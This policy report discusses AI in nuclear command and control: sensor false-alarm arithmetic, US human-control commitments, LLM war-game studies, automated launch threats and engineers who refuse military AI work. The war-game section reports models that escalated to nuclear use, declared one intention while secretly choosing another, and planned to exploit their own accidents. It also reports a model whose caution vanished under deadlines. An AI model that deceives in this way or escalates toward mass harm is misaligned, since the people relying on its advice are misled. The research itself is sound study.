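1. Sensing. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars pick up the missile once it rises above the horizon. Partly automated software already helps to detect and track launches, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was likely to be a missile.
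2. Assessment. Officers decide whether the warning is real and how sure they are. A model could help by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or by noticing that a sensor is faulty. DIU has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.
3. Conference. Officers bring the president and senior advisers together on a secure call, describe the attack and lay out the possible responses. Planners prepare those responses long in advance. AI could help choose targets in peacetime or summarize the options during the call, and one Senate bill would ban its use in nuclear targeting.
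4. Decision. The president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement. US policy rules AI out here.
5. Order. The president proves his identity with a code, military staff send a short coded message, and the crews who control the weapons authenticate it before they launch. Policy requires people to carry out the order. AI has a supporting role in protecting the networks from cyberattack.

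In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) give only one example of recent progress, network protection. They think nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, described a similar attitude in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He said nuclear specialists had weapons programs to deliver and did not see why they should start talking about AI.

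AI outside NC3 can also affect nuclear decisions. In a study for the British Foreign Office, RAND examined the command systems of conventional forces, which increasingly depend on commercial cloud services, satellites and communications networks. It concluded that a government may be tempted to strike first if it doubts that its command systems and ability to retaliate would survive an attack. A technology company with no nuclear contract could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war, for example by supplying software that makes conventional strikes on an enemy's command posts much faster.

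### What "human in the loop" covers

American officials have promised several times to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different steps.

| Statement | What it reserves for people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning and targeting; any means of checking |
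| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Advice to the president; any penalty |
| Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 (not law) | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Warning and targeting |

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is the broadest of these commitments to human control because it covers the information that reaches the president. A later administration can replace it without asking Congress. The statement by Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Peru was China's first public agreement with the United States on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance.

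A few weeks later, Congress declared in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards include the functioning of the weapons and the checks that an order is genuine. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position that Biden and China had already taken. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section's official title describes it as a "sense of Congress", a form lawmakers normally use for nonbinding opinions. The section sets a policy that officials should follow, but it is much weaker than a ban.

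The 2026 defense authorization act has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act apparently does not ban AI from making launch decisions, since the Senate Armed Services Committee put such a ban into its 2027 bill in June. Members of both parties first proposed the ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

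The ban is not yet law. On 14 July a motion to open debate on the Senate's bill failed with 50 of the 60 votes it needed and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act before Democrats take over both chambers, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outlook uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defense spending bill to be settled at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

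Other nuclear powers have also promised human control, but experts disagree about which ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having promised it in some form. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, political scientists who study automated nuclear threats, write that Russia has made no such pledge. If experts cannot agree on whether a government has promised something, the promise is probably too vague to restrain it in a crisis.

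All four American texts would allow a president to make a wholly human decision based on an incorrect machine-generated warning. The 2022 review comes closest to preventing this by requiring a human in the loop, but an officer who approves a model's assessment without the time or data to question it would arguably meet that requirement.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an accurate warning system will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a system picks up 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as test launches, space debris and sunlight on clouds, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. Suppose also that the system never misses an attack but wrongly raises the alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events. It would give about one false alarm a year and detect a real attack about once in a thousand years, so about one alarm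 in 1,000 would be real.

In symbols, if *p* is the chance that an event is an attack and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is very close to

*p* / (*p* + *f*) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 1/1,000

A second sensor with the same error rate would reduce false alarms if the system sounded the alarm only when both sensors reported an attack. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same harmless event only one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001). False alarms would then be as rare as attacks, and about half of all alarms would be real.

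US practice is to look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, because sunlight reflected off a cloud, for example, may cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite but not from a radar. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert.

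Using a single AI model to interpret both satellite and radar data can remove the protection of having two separate sensors. The sensors still work independently, but if the model has learned to treat a certain pattern as an attack, it may misread both sets of data for the same reason. The false-alarm rate for the pair is *f* × *c*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate of the first reading and *c* is the chance that the second reading is wrong when the first one is.

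| Arrangement | False alarms per harmless event | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 2 |
| Two sensors, with the second repeating a tenth of the first's errors | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| One model reading both, with every error shared | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One model reading both, every error shared, but ten times as accurate | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |

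The last row shows why the department shouldn't judge such a product by its error rate alone. A company could truthfully advertise a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes as either sensor, and the department would still get a much less trustworthy alarm than it had from two cruder sensors that failed for different reasons.

A model would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million by itself to match the two independent sensors. By the 3/*n* rule applied to Anthropic's nuclear classifier, proving that rate would require three million harmless events without a false alarm, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 events a year. Engineers could simulate the events, but the result would depend on how well the simulations matched reality. Testing each sensor separately to one in 1,000 would take only three years, and physics gives some reason to expect their errors to be independent.

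The political situation also affects the calculation. In a severe crisis, the chance that an ambiguous event is an attack might rise from one in a million to one in 1,000. A single sensor's alarm would then be right half the time, and two independent alarms would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Officers therefore have to interpret the same signals differently depending on world events. Agahi doubts that AI systems would understand enough of the political and military context to do this.

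### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Another way to judge AI's place in NC3 is to test models in simulated crises. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run imaginary countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged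 from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

Payne reports that 95 percent of the games reached tactical nuclear use and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme step it had picked.

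The 95 percent figure, which King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeated in announcing the study, probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne gave each option a score and counted scores of 450 and above as tactical use. A threat of strategic attack scores 850 and a final nuclear warning scores 950, though neither involves firing a weapon, so a model that went straight from conventional fighting to a threat would seem to count as having used one. The tables also include accidents, which is why GPT-5.2 appears to have started an all-out war in 14 percent of its games though it never chose to.

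A more useful finding for the Defense Department is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. It lost every game without a time limit, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won 75 percent of its games and crossed the 450 threshold in all of them. An official who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' stories, since no scenario was run both with and without a time limit.

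The games are weak evidence of what a real leader would do with a model's advice. Every game ended with a winner, and the prompts pushed the models toward taking risks. In one scenario, the prompt for a rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again". No real cities were at risk, and the models had no staff or allies to argue with them. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His study is better evidence that a model's caution can depend on how someone frames the problem, and officers in a real crisis would frame it under pressure.

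Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, collecting 380,560 answers. The models had to recommend one of a few listed options. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time and nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time.

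The two studies do not really contradict each other. Payne's models had to keep playing against an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single recommendation, with nothing to win. GPT-5.2 was the only model tested in both.

The benchmark's most worrying result for crisis advice is the models' inconsistency. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some tries and something milder on others. Part of this inconsistency comes from the test, because the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Reducing the randomness would make a model repeat itself more often without improving its advice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

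The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). The researchers could not tell whether this gap reflected real differences in doctrine or a bias from the models' training. They also had no human answers for comparison, so the study cannot show whether the models were more or less warlike than generals.

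### Threats that carry themselves out

The main reason to fear that some government will automate its launch decision is that doing so might make its nuclear threats more credible. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike against another nuclear power risks destruction in return, so the other side may doubt the threat. Fear of retaliation would not stop a machine set to launch whatever happens. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and for contact with the leadership. If it detected an explosion and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

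In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO struck its forces there. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO strike. British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

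They ran the experiment three times:

| Participants | Belief that Russia would launch | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference (about 39 percent either way) | About 9 points lower with automation |

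The results are mixed, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge. The members of Parliament were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, even though they did not think a launch was more likely. Perhaps they were less sure of their estimate, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The first group of citizens also thought an automated system was over 13 points more likely to launch by mistake, which might itself be a reason to give in.

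The scenario favored the threat in one respect, because participants knew that the machine was real, while a government facing such a claim would have to wonder whether it was a bluff. With just 117 politicians from one country, the nine-point difference could also easily shrink in a repeat. Still, a Russian leader who believed the result might want an automated system, or want others to think he had one, and the American promises do nothing to remove that incentive.

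In an article summarized by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, Schwartz and Horowitz recommended NATO exercises to rehearse a response and a binding international ban on automated launch. They also suggested making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that governments would have less reason to fear losing their leaders and weapons in a first strike. Some supporters of automation in the United States share that fear. In War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the country needs its own dead hand.

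### What outside technologists have contributed

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, has made NC3 one of its main subjects. It brings together technologists, officials and industry leaders, and runs its nuclear work from a center named after George Shultz, a former secretary of state, and William Perry, the former defense secretary who hosted the 1993 dinner. In 2019 its predecessor helped organize a workshop at Stanford on how the nuclear powers' command systems work. In a 2023 report, the institute examined how adding AI to NC3 could affect a crisis and proposed ways for rival governments to reassure one another.

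Unlike an AI company, the institute has no model to sell to the people it advises. Its staff attended the 2026 deterrence symposium of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, to talk with practitioners and discuss early findings on AI in NC3, according to *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026). The institute also runs the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which gives mid-career national security professionals hands-on training in AI. This training is useful because officers who have seen a model give different answers to the same question will probably treat its output with more care.

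The institute's most ambitious project is CATALINK, a proposed communication system that leaders could use in a crisis even if the internet and ordinary networks had failed. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, but most pairs of nuclear rivals have weaker links, and CATALINK would connect many governments at once. It would help most in a situation Payne built into his games, in which one side escalates by accident and the other cannot tell that it was an accident. A leader could explain the accident within minutes, but the other leader would still have to believe the explanation. In Payne's games, some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

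It is hard to show that any of this has changed how the United States runs its nuclear forces. No nuclear power is publicly known to have adopted CATALINK. The institute's ideas may well have influenced officials who attended its workshops, but officials rarely say where their ideas come from, and much of their NC3 work is secret. The human-control promises match what the institute and many others had recommended, but that does not show who persuaded whom.

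The advocacy group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it worked with the House and Senate armed services committees and helped develop key parts of Section 1638. This is Encode's own account, and the section is a statement of policy rather than a ban, but readers can find it in the published law. Outsiders who want to influence NC3 may therefore do better to approach Congress, which publishes its decisions, than command centers that cannot discuss their own.

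### How far AI should go

The best argument for AI in nuclear warning is that it could give people more time. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the interval between detection and impact, while satellites and radars collect more data than analysts can read in a crisis. A model that sorted the data in seconds could leave officers more of that interval to think. AI might also prevent some false alarms, since several past ones came from technical failures that software could now spot. Errors would still occur without AI, because people under pressure also misread screens.

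Opponents doubt that the extra time would be used for thinking, a worry that Jack Shanahan also had about Maven. People may also find it hard to reject a confident assessment on a screen. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the next officer in his position might trust the machine. A model is harder to question than the rule-based software of Petrov's day, because even its engineers often cannot explain a particular answer. It would have to learn to detect a large nuclear attack without real examples, because no country has ever detected one. An intruder who tampered with it could cause a false alarm or hide a real attack. Agahi also cites the Minab school strike as a warning, though nobody has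 shown publicly that AI picked the school.

The United States has less need for fast nuclear decisions because some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them. A president who waited for better information could therefore still retaliate after an attack. The country might lose its land-based missiles by waiting, which would be serious, but much less so than answering an attack that never happened. A country that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike has a stronger reason to automate. If AI ever made submarines easy to find, the American position would get worse too.

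Most of the promises reserve the launch decision for the president, which is necessary but does little to protect him from a bad warning. Keeping the two kinds of sensor evidence apart until a person compares them would help more. AI could look for faulty equipment, defend networks and even help interpret data from each sensor, provided that separate teams trained the models on separate datasets and officers could always see the original readings. No single model should combine all the evidence into one score. DIU's plan to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence could be valuable for tracking threats in general, but if officers used the combined picture to confirm a nuclear attack, they could lose the independence between sensors that makes confirmation useful.

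The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be separate sensor channels, which each government could adopt without trusting any other. The Defense Department would also have to test its warning crews by feeding them realistic false alarms and counting how often they overruled the machine. The Senate committee's bill would assign testing of AI-enabled weapons to the department's independent testing office, and warning software would be a natural addition. But the administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

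## Why some engineers refuse military work, and what refusal changes

Engineers at AI companies have no vote on defense contracts, but since 2018 some have protested, organized unions or quit. Their refusal can affect the terms of military work, though it usually doesn't stop the work from being done. Defenders of military work often argue that refusal accomplishes nothing because another company or engineer will take the job.

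### What refusers object to

Some engineers oppose helping to make weapons at all, so better contract language or a more accurate model would not answer their objection. In 2018 thousands of Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war." Sofia Liguori, who worked at Google DeepMind on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October 2026. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she could not stay at a company helping to build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war."

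Others distrust a particular government. Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, began his campaign after officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people in January 2026. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved, and turned to the Pentagon contract later. *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (Carroll, 2026) quotes a union member at DeepMind who feared AI "being used to empower authoritarianism." Engineers with this worry might build the same system for a different administration, but a promise to obey the law won't reassure them if they expect the government to break it.

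Doubt about reliability is the objection closest to Anthropic's argument against autonomous weapons. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, considers current models "not robust enough" for military use, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Good testing or better models could resolve this doubt. But Kirsch also complained that Google could see little of how the Pentagon used its models, so he would have had trouble learning whether they had improved enough.

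The last objection concerns consent. An engineer who joins Anduril knows that it makes weapons, while many people joined Google to work on search or science. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity: "Suddenly, the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways." The DeepMind union's organizers want a right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. That right would protect someone assigned to a targeting tool, but it would do little for someone who improves Gemini's general reasoning, because that work improves every version of the model, including the military one.

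### How common these views are

The best survey evidence dates from 2020 and 2021. In the spring of 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). RAND surveyed software engineers the following year, and CSET later compared the two studies. There seems to be no similar survey of engineers from 2025 or 2026. Pollsters did question the public during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*.

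| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues, 2020 | 160 AI professionals, of whom 140 answered this question | Whether they felt "negative, neutral, or positive about working on an AI project funded by" the department | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under a quarter negative |
| RAND, 2021 | 1,178 software engineers, including some at defense contractors | How comfortable they were with various military uses of AI | Most were comfortable with many uses; 71% were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |
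| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 US adults | Whether penalizing Anthropic was overreach or necessary for national security | 47% overreach, 29% necessary |
| Change Research, March 2026 | 1,541 registered voters | Whether they sided with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure |

Only 4 percent of the people CSET emailed replied, and RAND's response rate was 1.1 percent. Aiken and colleagues removed references to defense from the invitation and got about the same response rate, which is mildly reassuring, but they cannot rule out that people with strong feelings were either more likely or less likely to answer. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, when few engineers worked on a single model that could serve every customer.

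CSET's most useful finding is that a project's purpose strongly affects whether engineers are willing to work on it. CSET randomly assigned each respondent one of several hypothetical contracts. Of those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Only 42 percent were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers, similar to a product Microsoft was then developing for the Army. Each group had only 19 to 27 people, so 42 percent means eight engineers, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was too large to explain by chance. Asked in their own words for the best reason not to take such work, 59 percent of respondents mentioned doing harm. Many others objected to publishing restrictions or bureaucracy, which are practical rather than moral concerns.

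The 2026 polls don't directly measure engineers' views, and the wording of one probably helped Anthropic. Change Research told voters that the company's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth wanted support "without conditions". A question that mentioned soldiers' lives might have produced a different split.

Petitions are another rough measure. More than 4,000 Google employees protested in 2018, nearly 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by its parent company, Alphabet. Nearly 1,000 signed the 2026 open letter, about half of one percent of a workforce of about 190,000. Some of that fall must reflect fear or ignorance rather than a change of mind. Liguori told the BBC that "people are scared of retaliation", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google denies this and points to its confidential reporting channels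 and its rules against retaliation.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Google did what the 2018 protesters asked. After the letter and several resignations, it announced that it would not renew its 18-month contract to help Project Maven analyze drone footage. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, any other technology meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Defense Department cloud contract, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley’s military turn*. Some Microsoft employees asked their company to drop out too, but it stayed in and won the contract in October 2019.

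Maven continued with other suppliers, eventually including Anthropic. Protest became harder inside Google. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed its internal social network and many mailing lists. In 2024, Google fired several employees who had protested against its work with the Israeli military, according to Gordon's *‘Better put some chips down or you’re going to miss out’* (2025).

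In February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges, which had lasted less than seven years. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, cowrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

Turner, writing as turntrout in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, points out that in 2018 Hassabis, the Google scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind pledged not to "participate in nor support the development" or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis now maintains that the company's principles have not changed. The classified contract Google signed in April 2026 gives him some support, since it includes language against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. But the 2018 principles ruled out weapons whether or not a person was in control, so that part has plainly changed.

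### The letters of 2026

In late February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The signers asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Defense Department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The letter had just over 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) covered it, and eventually had nearly 1,000 from Google and about 100 from OpenAI.

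Google and OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter supporting Anthropic that Defense Department officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They said this strategy would work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (*Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*).

The theory assumes that each company wanted to refuse and held back only because it feared being alone. But by the day of the deadline, two companies' positions were public. Anthropic had refused, and Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and some classified work. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement that day. A company that wants the business has a reason to sign when a rival refuses. Only a binding joint commitment would have removed that incentive. Employees could not make one on their employers' behalf,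 and competition law might have stopped the companies from making one.

Google's staff had two more months. More than 100 of its AI employees wrote to Dean asking for Anthropic's limits, according to The Decoder, and Turner pressed his own proposal on senior managers. On 27 April hundreds of AI researchers urged Pichai to refuse all classified work. They warned in a letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Google signed the deal anyway within days and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it to them.

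Turner resigned in June. Dean left in August, but Turner notes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that no public information connects Dean's departure to the contract.

Some DeepMind staff in London are trying to form a union. In April, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed the idea, according to Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts*, but that figure covers only people who had already joined a union. In May, Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that the company had declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and had offered mediated talks. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union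 Ballot* (2026). On 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) still described the vote as upcoming.

Even a clear win might not affect the contracts. British law can force an employer to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to a right to refuse projects, or a strike would have to force it to. "We should have gone on strike this year," Liguori said in an interview quoted by HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

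### Does refusal only change who gets the contract?

Objections from companies or their engineers did not make the Defense Department give up Maven or JEDI. The same was true when Anthropic's deadline expired, and that case is the strongest evidence because OpenAI signed an agreement with the department the same day.

Protest can still change the terms of a deal. OpenAI's agreement set off dissent among its staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Within days OpenAI added limits on surveillance using purchased data, which improved the agreement despite their gaps.

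Google's deal attracted less attention, and its terms are weaker. The contract describes the models as "not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise, and adds that they "should not be used" in either way. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon to anything. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said OpenAI's contract at least seemed to guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance.

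The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that loud public protest can win better terms. Google was in a worse bargaining position because by late April the department had already signed OpenAI and xAI and had shown how it would treat a company that held out. OpenAI has also published only part of its contract, and other clauses may undo the guarantee. No one can separate the effect of staff pressure from that of customers canceling their subscriptions.

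Refusal has affected timing somewhat, though less each time. The 2018 protest helped keep Google, then one of the world's strongest AI research companies, out of weapons work for nearly seven years. The public record does not show how much this slowed Maven. Replacing Claude on classified networks took about seven months in 2026, but the department kept using Claude during that time. With eight companies now signed up for classified work, the next refusal will probably cause less delay.

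There is little evidence on recruitment because companies do not publish how many candidates turn them down over military work. Megan Milam, an Anduril executive, said in 2025 that her company had gone from "the most controversial company in tech" six years earlier to attracting "a lot of enthusiasm". She has an interest in saying so, but the investment figures support her claim. Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs have weakened engineers' bargaining power and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. Resignations may also make the next protest smaller, because the people who leave are the most likely to have signed the next letter, and new hires arrive knowing that the company does military work.

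The engineers who refused military work in 2018 may have had their greatest effect on public rules. Weeks after Google said it would leave Maven, the Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles. The timing suggests that the protest influenced the request, since the department wanted technologists back. The principles do not seem to have won over many engineers. Two-thirds of CSET's respondents had never heard of them, and over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work with the department, though nearly all the others said they were more willing. The principles were a limited victory, since Hegseth was able to leave them out of his 2026 strategy. Some OpenAI employees are now backing the Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee that campaigns for stronger AI regulation.

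### The case for serving

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote in 2020 that if the country asks people to put themselves in harm's way, "we have a duty to give them what they need to do their job." In his book *The Technological Republic* he mocks founders who talked of lofty purposes and then built photo-sharing apps. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that the country faces its worst threat since the Cold War and says a third world war may have already begun. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, argues that investment in defense technology helps "to deter unnecessary wars". On this view, an engineer who refuses military work prevents no killing and may make war more likely by leaving a democracy weaker than its rivals.

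All three men make money when the department buys more, which is a reason to check their claims about the size of the threat. The argument about soldiers does not depend on that interest, since a person with no shares in Palantir could make it just as well. But a duty to equip soldiers does not require supplying whatever officials request, and it is a reason not to give soldiers a model that picks the wrong targets. The argument also has little to do with surveillance of Americans, which was half of what the 2026 letter was about.

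Another argument is that refusal leaves decisions to less careful people. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a version of it in 2018, when he said that staying in defense work would let the company take part in the debate over how to use new technology responsibly. The philosopher Bernard Williams described the dilemma in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and can take a job developing them. If George declines, a more zealous chemist will do it. Someone who looks only at results will tell George to accept. Williams thought that this gives too little weight to George's convictions and to the fact that he would be the one doing the work. An engineer who believes it is wrong to help kill people can therefore accept everything Karp says about replacement and still refuse.

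Engineers who care mainly about results have to ask how much influence they would have if they stayed. Smith's argument assumes they would have a lot. Turner spent months trying to change Google's contract from inside and failed. OpenAI's staff did better, but they objected in public, while customers were leaving and the company was embarrassed. An employee who stays and says nothing has the weakest claim to be making military AI more careful, unless they work on testing or safety, where a careful engineer may prevent an error that outsiders never hear about.

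## How military AI differs from earlier disputes between technologists and the state

Scientists and engineers argued with the US government about the atomic bomb, missile defense and encryption long before Google's staff protested against Project Maven. In 2016, some also helped the government find security flaws in its websites. Military AI has something in common with each of these cases, and comparing them helps show which of its problems are new to officials.

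### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the wartime bomb project, wrote to the secretary of war about the weapon they had helped create. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, whose members included Glenn Seaborg and Leo Szilard, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. In the Franck Report (1945), they conceded that they had no authority on international policy. They wrote anyway because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

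The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before anyone decided whether to use it on Japan. It also warned that secrecy would protect the American lead for only three or four years, because physicists elsewhere understood the basic science. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The scientists had pressed for the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one, but Germany had surrendered in May.

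On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test explosion, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*. Gene Dannen, who published the signers' job titles, drew on two government lists that classed many signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date they had left the project. He concluded that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

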